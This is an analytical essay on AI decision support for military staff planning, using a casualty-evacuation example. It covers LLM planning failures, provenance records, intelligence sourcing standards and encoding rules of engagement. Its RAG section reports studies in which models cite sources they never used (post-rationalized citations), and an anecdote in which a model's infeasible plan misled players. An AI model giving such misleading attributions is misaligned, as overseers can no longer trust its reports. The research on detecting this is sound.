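Language models have done worse where nobody has prepared the numbers for them. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) found that Scale AI's Donovan system lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. After an experiment with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, Wilcox and Metcalf listed the same two deficits and added unreliable memory beyond the amount of text the model can take in at once. The two papers share an author and both concern the US Army's use of such tools, so they are closer to one finding than two. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues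 (2025) give some separate support in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*. They adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to draft options for a battalion. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent answers and handled graphics poorly.

A field unit reached a similar view. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Col. Ryan Bell's brigade gave each staff section its own language model trained on doctrine and took the models to a major exercise in April 2026. The brigade found several uses for them but did not use them to develop courses of action because, in Bell's words, they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". By autumn 2025, according to Small Wars Journal, instructors at the Army's staff college were working around this problem by giving their model ready-made probability tables for missile engagements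 and a map graphic with lettered and numbered grid squares.

Donovan ran on GPT-4o in the Army War College's games, and newer models may calculate and read maps better, which is a reason to test the model a unit actually has. Even with a newer model, a separate program is a better check on the arithmetic, because it can add up vehicles and hours exactly with very little computing.

One of those games shows what happens without such a check. On 18 July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf recount, a team planning an operation for the US Army in the Pacific asked Donovan for a solution early in the game. Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team built on it, and about thirty minutes into play the players realised that it could not work. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf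 call their evidence anecdotal, and it comes from one team on one day. The plan did fit the mission goals well, which seems to be why the team found it persuasive.

The same thing can happen to Option A. Suppose four of the eight ambulances are already committed to another unit. The other four can carry sixteen patients at a time, so the convoy has to make two trips. Loading takes 30 minutes, the drive 100, unloading 20, the return 100, the second loading 30 and the second drive 100. The last fourteen patients arrive after 380 minutes, 20 minutes past the 360-minute deadline.

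None of the "serves" links has changed. Driving the north road still leads to the hospital and avoids the town. If the scoring program counts a single journey, Option A also keeps its 7 for time and its total of 7.6. Without a check on resources, a link to a goal can justify a plan that the unit cannot carry out, and the justification looks the same as one for a sound plan.

Each "uses" link should record which inventory the system checked, when it checked, and how much was left after other commitments. If no check was run, the link should be marked as unchecked, even if the model's overview describes the plan as feasible.

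## Linking a recommendation to its evidence

Option A's safety score of 8.2 depends on one judgement, that the north road is clear. Nobody on the staff has seen the road today. Their only evidence is the 40-minute-old drone image and the 9-hour-old patrol report, both of which show the road open. A "rests on" link that stops at "drone image" is of limited use to an analyst, because several people and programs handle the image before the planner reads a figure for the road, and any of them can introduce an error.

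### One fact from the drone to the planner

Suppose the system issues its recommendation at 14:00. By then, the fact "the north road is clear" has gone through five steps, and each has to leave a record.

| Time | Step | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:20 | Collection | A drone photographs the road | Drone, camera, crew, position, weather, time of the picture, and who asked for it |
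| 13:30 | Processing | Image software crops the picture and labels the road "clear" | The original picture, the software version, each change, the software's error rates |
| 13:35 | Fusion | A second program combines the label with other reports | Every report it read, the weight it gave each one, the chance before and after |
| 13:40 | Database entry | The program writes "north road, clear, 0.82" to a shared database | Time of the picture and time of the entry, in separate fields |
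| 14:00 | Use | The planner reads the entry and turns it into a safety score | The version of the entry, the formula, the score |

The database needs both time fields. At 14:00 the entry is 20 minutes old but the picture is 40 minutes old, so a planner that reads only the time of entry will treat the information as half its actual age. The error grows whenever somebody copies the entry into a new table.

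The processing step needs error rates as well as a confidence figure, because the confidence that image software often attaches to a label can be high even when the label is wrong. Error rates are measured by running the software on pictures of roads whose real state somebody has checked.

Fusion is the hardest step to reconstruct, since the combined result can contradict one of the inputs. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) gives an example set in a marketplace. Software watching the security cameras detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. The system then finds rhythmic chanting in the sound from nearby acoustic sensors, and the two together point to a harmless local dance. In the version it discusses, recognising the dance takes cultural knowledge, so the machine passes the video and the sound to an experienced person.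 A trace that kept only the camera's label would support the conclusion that violence had broken out. The person's knowledge is also evidence, so it needs its own node in the trace.

In their architecture, information also flows back down, so a conclusion can change the settings of the software below it or redirect sensors. This could bias the evacuation ranking. If the system requested a drone over the north road because it already ranked Option A higher, the staff would have a fresh picture of A's road and nothing on B's. The ranking would then partly reflect where the drone was sent, so the collection record should include who or what requested the picture.

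Preece and Cerutti propose attaching three layers of explanation to a fused result. In the marketplace example, the first layer would show which movements in the video led to the label, the second would explain how the system inferred a dance from the video and sound, and the third would show that the system had considered both a harmless and an aggressive interpretation. The paper reports no trial of this design with soldiers.

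### Writing the history down in PROV

The drone, the image software and the planner may come from three different companies, so they need a common format for these records. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published one in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types:

- An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as the picture, the label or the database entry.
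- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as the drone flight or the fusion run.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The drone crew is an agent, and so is a piece of running software.

Relations connect the three, and their names are in the past tense because a provenance record describes what has already happened. In the standard's own notation, without the lines that declare each item, the history of the road estimate looks like this:

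```
wasGeneratedBy(image, flight, 2026-03-02T13:20:00)
wasAttributedTo(image, droneCrew)
used(reading, image, 2026-03-02T13:30:00)
wasGeneratedBy(label, reading, 2026-03-02T13:31:00)
wasAttributedTo(label, imageSoftware)
wasDerivedFrom(label, image)
used(fusion, label, 2026-03-02T13:35:00)
used(fusion, patrolReport, 2026-03-02T13:35:00)
wasGeneratedBy(estimate, fusion, 2026-03-02T13:36:00)
wasDerivedFrom(estimate, label)
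```

The first line means that the flight produced the image at 13:20, and the third means that the reading activity began using it at 13:30. The planner's run at 14:00 adds another group of lines that ends with the safety score.

The patrol report appears in a "used" line but not in a "wasDerivedFrom" line. Suppose the fusion program opens every report about the road but gives no weight to any that is more than 6 hours old. The program has then used the patrol report, but the estimate would be the same without it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. For a derivation, a process must use one thing and then produce another, and the first must also have influenced the second.

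The standard does not specify how to establish that influence. A vendor could write a "wasDerivedFrom" line for every file its program opened, and the record would still be correctly formed. A "rests on" link in the trace should mean derivation, and a removal test is the way to confirm it.

PROV also has a delegation relation, which records that one agent acted on behalf of another that keeps some of the responsibility. A reviewer can use it to trace the image software to the officer who put it into service. A named set of provenance statements, called a bundle, is itself an entity and can have its own provenance. PROV can therefore record, for example, that the manufacturer's software wrote the image's history.

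PROV describes where information came from, but the ten lines above don't record whether the drone crew is reliable or how likely the road is to be clear.

### How intelligence analysts grade sources and state doubt

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets their rules for describing quality and doubt in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates both to January 2015. ODNI wrote them for finished intelligence analysis, not for a brigade's planning software, but they cover most of what a "rests on" link should contain.

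Under Directive 206, an analyst must cite a source whenever the text names it or a specific part of the analysis depends on it. The citation gives the originator, an identifier that lets a reader find the source, the title, the date and the classification. It should point to the most original source available in a usable form. A short source descriptor covers factors that affect the source's quality, such as the age of the information, possible deception, bias, and the technical conditions of collection. Background material that affects no specific judgement goes in a separate, optional list. In the evacuation, the drone image would get a full citation, and the patrol report that the fusion program did not use would belong in the optional list at most.

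ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a group, covering which matter most and where they agree or conflict. For Option A, the summary could read: "The estimate depends on one image. An earlier patrol also found the road open, but its report is 9 hours old and the program did not use it."

Directive 203 deals with doubt, and separates two things that people often run together. Likelihood is the chance that something is true. The directive assigns words to bands of probability:

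| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the number of sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst would write, "The north road is very likely clear. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on a single image." A score of 0.82 stored alone in a database records only the likelihood. It is also near the bottom of the "very likely" band, and at 0.79 the word would be "likely".

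Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. One important assumption here is that nothing has changed on the road since 13:20.

Military intelligence staffs, including those of NATO countries, commonly grade individual reports with a letter for the source and a number for the information. This scheme is often called the Admiralty code.

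| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two halves of the grade are separate because a reliable patrol can make a mistake and an unreliable informant can be right. F and 6 mean that nobody has a basis for a grade, so a program that converts the letters to the numbers 1 to 6 will wrongly rank an unknown source below a proven liar. The grade also does not change as the report gets older, so a patrol report graded B2 at 05:00 is still marked B2 at 14:00, whatever has happened on the road since.

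In January 2025 the same office extended these duties to AI in Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The directive requires AI to let staff meet Directives 203 and 206 where relevant, and to keep data traceable from inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". It does not specify how much is practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations, and they remain accountable for the analysis. Federal News Network reports that a separate December 2024 standard sets out how agencies must cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI.

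### From the image to a safety score of 8.2

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, produces the 0.82. Three numbers go into it. Before the image, the fusion program puts the chance that the road is clear at 0.5. If the road is clear, the chance that the image shows it clear is 0.9. If the road is blocked, the chance that the image still shows it clear is 0.2, perhaps because trees hide the obstacle. Then

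P(clear | image) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The same calculation is easier to follow with a hundred roads. Fifty are clear, and the images show 45 of these as clear. The other fifty are blocked, but the images wrongly show 10 of them as clear. So 55 roads look clear, and 45 of them actually are.

The planner multiplies the chance by ten to get a safety score of 8.2. Without the image, the chance stays at 0.5 and the score is 5.0.

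Each of the three inputs needs its own evidence. The 0.9 and 0.2 should come from tests of this software on roads like this one. If a wood covers much of the north road and the software misses obstacles there 40% of the time, the chance is 0.45 / 0.65, or 0.69, and the score drops to 6.9. The 0.5 is a starting point for a program with no information about the road. If lorries have used the road without trouble all week and an analyst starts from 0.7, the same image gives 0.91. A trace that records only "safety 8.2, rests on drone image" omits all three numbers, which a commander who wanted to dispute the score would probably question first.

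The last step, multiplying by ten, treats a blocked road as the only danger to the convoy, although an ambush can happen on a clear road. The score labeled "safety" therefore measures passability, and the trace should show the formula so that someone can object.

### Four ways the link goes wrong

**Stale entries.** The 0.82 is the chance that the road was clear at 13:20. The calculation doesn't cover the 40 minutes since then, so the planner is assuming that nothing has changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something has blocked a clear road in that time, and that nobody has reopened a blocked one. The chance that the road is clear now falls to 0.82 × 0.9, or about 0.74, which gives a score of 7.4 and changes the analyst's wording from "very likely" to "likely".

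The system needs a rate of ageing for each type of fact, rather than one expiry time for everything. A report that a bridge can carry an ambulance may hold for months, while a report that a crossroads is empty may be wrong in five minutes. PROV's invalidation relation marks an entity as no longer valid, with a time and a cause, while keeping it on record. But a person or program has to record the invalidation, and until then an outdated entry looks the same as a current one.

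**Counting one source twice can inflate the safety score.** Suppose the drone crew radios brigade that the north road is clear, and brigade includes this in its hourly summary. The fusion program now has an image and a summary that agree. Bayes' rule is quicker to apply here using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The image multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so even odds become 4.5, which is the same 0.82 chance as before. If the program treats the summary as a second independent sighting, it multiplies by 4.5 again and gets 20.25, a chance of 0.95 and a safety score of 9.5. The correct score is still 8.2, because the summary only repeats the drone crew's report.

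An analyst could make the same mistake without any arithmetic by raising the information grade to 1, "confirmed by other sources". The derivation links guard against this because a program can use them to trace the image label and the summary back to the same picture. W3C gives a similar case, in which decision-makers receive the same piece of knowledge from several sources, as a reason for keeping the provenance of provenance records. The rule in Directive 206 about citing the most original source also guards against the mistake, provided that the summary still names its source. If brigade wrote only "road reported clear", the summary can't be traced to the picture.

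Following the links back does not reveal every dependence between reports. Two drones can take two pictures on two flights, with no common ancestor in the record, and the same image software can miss the same camouflage net in both. Such reports are only partly independent, so the program should give the second one less than full weight. How much less depends on the software's errors, which the provenance record does not measure.

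**Sources that the reader may not see.** The evidence for a route may include a radio intercept that the convoy commander is not cleared to read. Directive 206 lets analysts omit parts of a citation so that it is no more secret than the text around it, as long as a cleared reader can still find the source. Some identifiers are unclassified and can stay when everything else is removed. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines, which are versions of a report for wider release, at the lowest classification that still protects the sources. Similarly, a trace can show the commander that a source exists, with its date and grade, while hiding its content. The commander then knows how much of the recommendation they are taking on trust, and whom to ask about it.

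Under Directive 505, if an AI system could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification of all that data, unless established guidance allows a different marking. A planning system exposed to one top-secret report could in principle produce a route that the drivers are not allowed to see.

When time is short, Directive 206 lets an agency send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. That suits an agency's archive, but the evacuation will be over in 6 hours, so the full sourcing could arrive too late to help.

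**Contrary evidence left out.** At 13:50 a local driver phones to say that a lorry has overturned on the north road. If such a call is three times as likely when the road is blocked as when it is clear, the odds that the road is clear fall from 4.5 to 1.5, the probability to 0.6 and the safety score to 6.0. If the program never processes the call, the score stays at 8.2, but every link in the trace is correct and the trace looks complete.

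Directive 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information. The trace should therefore use a "rests on" link to connect the estimate to the driver's call, just as it does for the image, and mark each link to show whether the item raised or lowered the chance. Without the marks, readers will take every "rests on" link as support. The trace should also list what the system found about the road but did not use, with the reason for each omission, such as the age of the patrol report. An analyst should stop if a phone call is listed as unused without a reason.

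### Language models that cite their sources

Much of a staff's evidence is text, such as patrol reports, brigade summaries and messages from civilians. Language models can answer questions about it through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into short passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the passages that match best, often by counting shared words, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer and cites the passage each sentence is meant to come from. Systems can retrieve rules of engagement the same way, but the rules must then be applied to the situation.

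*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes systems that cite while they write from systems that write first and look for sources afterwards. The second method needs less computing, but the survey warns that the answer may not match the sources, since the system produced it independently of them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, since a source that the system finds after writing a sentence cannot have produced that sentence.

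Citing while writing is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee both of the things a reader may want from a citation. These are support, meaning that the cited passage backs up the sentence, and use, meaning that the model relied on the passage to write it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, and the document supports the statement and causally influenced it.

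A model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then find a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the model would have written the same sentence without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the result as "a misleading facade of credibility".

The difference matters to a staff when evidence turns out to be wrong or is withdrawn. Suppose a model writes "the north road is clear" and cites the patrol report, but took the claim from brigade's summary of the drone image. If the staff learns that the image shows a different road, a search of the trace will not flag the sentence. If the patrol leader withdraws the report instead, the search will flag the sentence even though it never depended on the report. A check of whether the report supports the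 sentence would have passed the citation in both cases.

Support is the easier of the two to test. Researchers usually have a second model judge whether the cited passage implies the sentence, then count how many citations pass and how many statements have at least one passing citation. These counts can make a system look better than it is. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. All five of its citations are for the word "novel" and the title, which was already in the question, and none are for "three months", the fact the user asked for. A military equivalent would cite a map for "north road" and nothing for "clear".

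### Measuring whether the model used the source

Whether a model actually used a document it cites is harder to test, because the answer doesn't show it. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, on real user questions with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four word fragments long, into a different document and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" without context gives the model no reason to cite that document, so if the model cites it, it is probably matching words.

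The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated topic and in 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer. These percentages cover only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, so the shares of all cases are lower. The experiment also had no control to show how often the model would have cited the document without the added phrase.

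Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

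In their main test, the planted words went into a passage the search had found but the first answer had not cited for that sentence. The table gives the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to that passage.

| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) |
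| RAGTruth | Web text | 2.9% (25 of 864) |

The control rate in this test was zero, because removing the four words restores the original input exactly and the model then gives its original answer. In another version, the researchers planted the words in passages that the first answer already cited for some other sentence, and counted any citation of those passages. The rates were 79% to 90% with the words planted and 100% without them, so the planted words had lowered the rate.

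Khan and Bhuyan point out that some citations may have moved because the model was following its instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and a passage does contain the claim's wording once the words are added. They did not check a sample by hand to find out how many citations moved for this reason. They also always added the words at the end of the passage, so a preference for text in that position would have the same effect.

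The experiment included three models that other researchers had trained from the same base to search for information, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the base model. The third did worse on all four question sets, but the difference was clear only on the web text, where it was 3 percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the models a fixed set of passages, although they had been trained to search for their own. Still, the result is consistent with the training, because a model that finds the right answer but cites the wrong source gets its full reward.

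The probe measures whether the model used a passage, not whether the passage supports the claim, and a reader who checks a moved citation will find the claim's own words in the passage. The base model also broke the rule of one citation per sentence in 35 of its 350 answers on Natural Questions and in 123 of 414 on the web text, and the researchers discarded those answers before the test.

Both models date from 2024, are weaker than current ones, and were tested on trivia questions. The rate differed fivefold between HAGRID and the web text, even with the same model and prompt, which suggests that no published rate will apply to patrol reports. A unit would have to measure the rate on its own documents.

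It can also reduce the number of links that depend on a model's citations. Ordinary code computes the safety score, so the program can record the label it read and the three probabilities it used. If a language model later turns that record into a paragraph for the commander, the trace should take its "rests on" links from the program's record and treat the model's citations only as suggestions about where to look. Directive 206 calls for a citation where a judgement depends on a source, but in these experiments a citation often showed only where similar words appeared.

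## Linking a recommendation to the rules of engagement

Even if a staff knows the north road is clear, it still has to find out whether an armed escort may use it and what the escort may do if it meets trouble. The "permitted by" and "forbidden by" links record the answers. A link is useful only if a person or a program has compared the terms of the rule with the facts of the action. A language model can write "Rule 4" beside Option B without making that comparison, just as it can cite a patrol report it never used.

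### Rule 4 as a clause that software can check

Suppose the rule reads, "Armed escorts will not operate within 500 metres of a school unless brigade approves." A driver can follow that sentence, but a program needs each part of it in a separate field, and filling in the fields raises questions that the sentence leaves open.

| Field | Entry for Rule 4 | What the drafter still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
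| Who | Armed escort vehicles of this force | Does the rule bind an ally's vehicles in the same convoy? |
| Action | Moving or halting | Does "operate" include driving past without stopping? |
| Where | Less than 500 metres from a school | From the building, or from the edge of the grounds? |
| When | From 1 March until someone replaces the rule | Does it apply at night, or when the school is closed? |
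| Exception | Brigade has approved the movement | One passage, or a whole day? |
| Approving authority | Brigade commander | Can the duty officer approve instead? |
| Source | Rules of engagement annex, paragraph 4, version 3 | Is version 3 still in force? |

Any of these answers can change a verdict. If a detour round the town centre passes 520 metres from the school building and 460 metres from the playground fence, Rule 4 applies only if the drafter measures from the fence. If a software engineer measures from the building because the map data stores each school as a single point, the engineer has decided what a rule of engagement means. Cole and colleagues expect commanders to ask higher authority immediately when a rule is unclear. The engineer should send the question up the same way, through the legal adviser, and the answer should be stored with the clause. Their handbook also assumes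 that each nation in a multinational force approves the rules for its own troops, so if two nations each supply an escort vehicle, Rule 4 may apply to only one of the vehicles.

With the fields settled, the clause takes a few lines of Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules:

```
verdict(Action, Time, permitted_if_approved) :-
    armed_escort(Action),
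    metres_to_school(Action, Metres),
    Metres < 500,
    \+ approved(brigade, Action, Time),
    \+ refused(brigade, Action).
```

`:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and `\+` means the program finds no record of something. An action is therefore "permitted if approved" when it involves an armed escort, comes within 500 metres of a school, and has no approval or refusal from brigade on file.

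The program can safely treat an unrecorded approval as not given, but it can't safely assume there is no school because none is recorded. If the map data omits the school, the program finds no distance to it, Rule 4 never applies, and Option B looks unrestricted. The action therefore needs a "rests on" link to the map the program searched, with the map's date.

### Deontic logic and rules that override others

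Rule 4 is a deontic rule, meaning one that states an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. According to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, the philosopher von Wright and others developed deontic logic from the 1950s as a logic with operators for these three ideas. Logicians usually write them O, P and F. If *p* stands for "the escort passes within 500 metres of the school", then in the standard system

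F *p* = O ¬*p*

P *p* = ¬F *p*

Forbidding the passage is the same as obliging the escort not to make it, and whatever the rules do not forbid, they permit.

Engineers who design autonomous systems more often use temporal logic, which describes what happens over time. They could use it to write "the escort never passes within 500 metres of the school". That statement is also true of a convoy that broke down before it reached the town, so it does not express a duty to stay away. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) argues for this reason that temporal logic alone is the wrong tool for obligations. It also translates Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars into a deontic logic and derives undesirable consequences from them. A legal adviser would want draft rules of engagement checked in the same way before a convoy has to follow them.

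Under the Sanremo convention on silence, a program should count an action as permitted only if some rule grants it, so the second equation doesn't suit rules of engagement. The program also needs a list of the measures that require a grant, or it will report loading the wounded as unauthorised. The handbook's compendium would be a starting point for this list, since it sorts its model rules into numbered series on matters such as warning shots, detention and carrying weapons.

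The standard system has other paradoxes, which *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes as well known. In one, an obligation to do something implies an obligation to do that thing or any other. If the escort must report its position, it follows that it must report its position or open fire. Nobody would read an order that way, so a program that lists ways of complying must not offer opening fire as a way to carry out this one. Logicians have proposed alternative systems, but according to the same paper, most of their effort has gone into finding the right axioms, and few implemented tools exist.

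The standard system also assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. This helps with drafting, because a program can search a set of rules for contradictions. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) translated deontic logic into a form that an existing theorem prover could handle and applied it to ethical codes for groups of agents. But some rules of engagement conflict on purpose, and the drafters expect one to prevail. Cole and colleagues state that a rule authorising deadly force also authorises every lesser degree of force the law permits, but that a commander may prohibit warning shots. Unless that prohibition overrides the general principle, a program will list warning shots as permitted for an escort authorised to use deadly force.

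Self-defence is the most important override, and nations differ on it. Under the US standing rules, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their unit. Some other nations let higher commanders limit that right. The system should therefore store the order of priority as data, with its source, and the trace should show which rule prevailed and on whose authority. The trace should also record each action separately. If gunmen fire on an escort that has driven past the school without approval, the escort has broken Rule 4 by being there, but it may still shoot back.

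Permissions can also expire. If brigade approves one passage between 14:30 and 15:30, a convoy due at the school at 15:00 has permission, but if loading overruns and it arrives at 15:40, the program should return "permitted if approved" again. The approval also covers only one passage, and with only four ambulances free, an escorted convoy would have to pass the school three times. Cole and colleagues expect commanders to seek such approvals by the quickest means and confirm them formally afterwards, so the record may hold a radio call at 14:10 and a written message at 14:40. Waiting for the message would delay the wounded by half an hour, while accepting the call means relying on somebody's note of it. The trace can store the approval as an evidence item with both times, its limits and the name of the person who gave it.

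### Four verdicts

A yes-or-no check would mislead the staff about both Rule 2 and Rule 4. Four possible verdicts are enough for the evacuation.

| Verdict | When the program returns it | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | A rule grants the action, the facts meet its conditions, and no stronger rule forbids it | Returning fire at gunmen who are shooting at the convoy | Somebody checks again if the facts change |
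| Forbidden | A rule bars the action, and nobody can lift the bar or the authority has refused | Taking an armed escort past the school after brigade has refused | The staff drops or alters the action |
| Permitted if approved | A named authority can lift the bar and has not yet answered | The same escort before brigade has answered | The staff calls brigade |
| Undecided | The answer depends on a term that needs human judgement | Firing at a car that is speeding towards the convoy | The convoy commander judges on the spot |

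If the program counted "permitted if approved" as forbidden, it would remove Option B from the list even though one call might get it approved. If it counted "undecided" as permitted, it would treat the escort as having authority that nobody has granted. The program may also lack a plain fact, such as whether a building is still a school. Somebody can look that up, so the program should prompt for that specific fact instead of returning "undecided".

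An option should take the worst verdict among the actions it plans. Uses of force that depend on what other people do should be judged separately, because any escorted convoy might end in a shooting, and the verdict on that shooting is open until it happens. If it counted against the whole option, Options A and B would both be undecided, and the commander would learn nothing from comparing their verdicts. For Option A, the trace should link the escort to the rule on carrying weapons, which Cole and colleagues include in every set of rules. It should list the possible shooting separately, with the text of Rule 2 and the name of the person who will have to judge it.

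The verdicts, like the 6-hour deadline, have to stay outside the weighted sum. Option B's score of 9 for time may be too high if the program counts the drive but not the wait for brigade's answer. Because the clause lists its conditions, the staff can also see what would change the verdict. For example, Rule 4 applies only to armed escorts, so the escort could leave the convoy before the 500-metre line and rejoin it on the other side, though this would be somewhat less safe.

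### Why Rule 2 ends in "undecided"

Unless somebody has already attacked the convoy, Rule 2 depends on demonstrated hostile intent. Cole and colleagues say this exists when all the facts known at the time support a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. No instrument can directly measure what a person could reasonably believe. If a car comes up behind the convoy at 80 kilometres an hour, sensors can measure its speed and distance and perhaps detect a long object on the back seat. A man rushing an injured child to the same hospital would produce the same readings.

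The escort's own behaviour also affects the evidence. The handbook lists measures that help a force find out what someone intends, from shouted questions, lights and noise to barriers and warning shots. Failure to respond is a possible sign of hostile intent, but a driver with the radio on may not have heard. Illuminating the other side with fire-control radar is another of these measures, but the handbook also lists radar as a sign of hostile intent, so the same reading can come from an attacker or from a nervous neighbour.

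A program can still help the convoy commander by showing the car's speed and distance, the warnings the escort has given and the seconds since the last one. It should also state which term it cannot settle and who must settle it. It should not add up the signs, because "four of seven indicators present" looks like a threshold, and the handbook rules out using one.

In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy, explains why such terms are hard to program. Some rules are so concrete that nobody can understand them without knowing how to apply them. Rule 4 comes close to this once its fields are filled in. Other rules depend on a single word. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses. This rule can be very restrictive or restrict very little, depending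 on how high the standard of reasonableness is. Schieman adds that ordinary judgements of what is reasonable draw on social norms, which vary between communities.

He has in mind weapons that select their own targets, and he leaves open whether engineers can overcome the difficulty. A decision-support system has an easier task because it can pass terms that are hard to interpret to a person, provided it can identify those terms. Drafters can arrange this by marking terms such as "hostile intent", "reasonable", "necessary" and "proportionate" in the rules, so that the system returns "undecided" for any clause containing one until a named person has ruled on it.

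### Proportionality

Suppose Option B goes ahead with brigade's approval. Gunmen in a building beside the school fire on the convoy, and the escort asks for an air strike on the building. If the law of attack governs the request, somebody has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Cole and colleagues provide an eleven-step model checklist. It starts with authority under the rules and the no-strike list, both of which software can look up. Next come the target's contribution to enemy action and the military advantage of destroying it. Then the commander asks whether civilian harm is likely, whether the rules permit any, whether another target would serve the same purpose with less risk, and whether the attacker has taken every feasible precaution and given a warning where possible. Step ten is proportionality, and step eleven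 permits the attack, with a duty to reassess if circumstances change.

A program could perform step ten only with something like this inequality:

forbid the attack if *H* > *k* · *M*

Here *H* is the expected civilian harm, *M* is the military advantage, and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage justifies. *H* can be estimated, though probably poorly. *M* has no natural unit, since nobody can say how many points stopping fire on thirty wounded people is worth. The law gives no value for *k*. The commander could set the weights for time, safety and disruption because they expressed the commander's own preferences, but anyone who fixes *k* in advance makes a legal judgement about every future strike without having seen any of them.

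Commanders can avoid part of the problem by setting stricter rules. In Cole and colleagues' examples, a commander who does not forbid all foreseeable civilian harm may still prohibit attacks likely to harm more than a stated number of people, or particular groups such as children. A program can compare an estimate with a cap, and for an attack beside a school in use, such a rule would often produce "forbidden" at step six, before anyone has to weigh anything. In return, the force gives up some attacks that the law would allow. The handbook generally applies these limits to mission accomplishment and not to self-defence, so the staff must still decide which body of rules the request falls under.

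Where no cap applies, the strike's "permitted by" link should lead to a named person's assessment. The assessment should include the harm they expected, the advantage they saw, described in their own words, and the time they made it.

### From English rules to logic

A lawyer and a programmer can encode a handful of rules by hand, but keeping forty rules up to date during an operation, in the versions of several allies, is a larger job. DARPA's *Human-Machine Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops* describes a research programme on this problem, CODORD, which aims to let people write obligations, permissions and prohibitions in plain English and have software translate them into a logical language. Other software could then check compliance with orders, laws, policies and ethics, and people could verify how it reached the result. The intended uses include applying rules of engagement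 as situations change, preserving commander's intent down the chain of command, and resolving differences in legal authority between allies.

The research that DARPA lists is less focused on the military. One contractor, SRI International, has an unpublished manuscript on translating regulations into logic programs when the software has incomplete or incorrect knowledge of the context. Work listed under another contractor, RTX BBN Technologies, covers tax law and other civilian law. None of the titles mentions rules of engagement.

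The largest of these projects, DeonticBench (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), gives models a written set of rules and a case and asks for the answer. It has 6,232 tasks on US federal income tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, though housing alone accounts for 5,314 of them. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, which a separate program runs. On small sets of the hardest cases, the best result was 44.4% for calculating tax and a macro-F1 of 46.6 for housing questions, which have yes-or-no answers (one housing entry in the full results is 46.8). Macro-F1 averages a model's scores on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, on a scale of 0 to 100.

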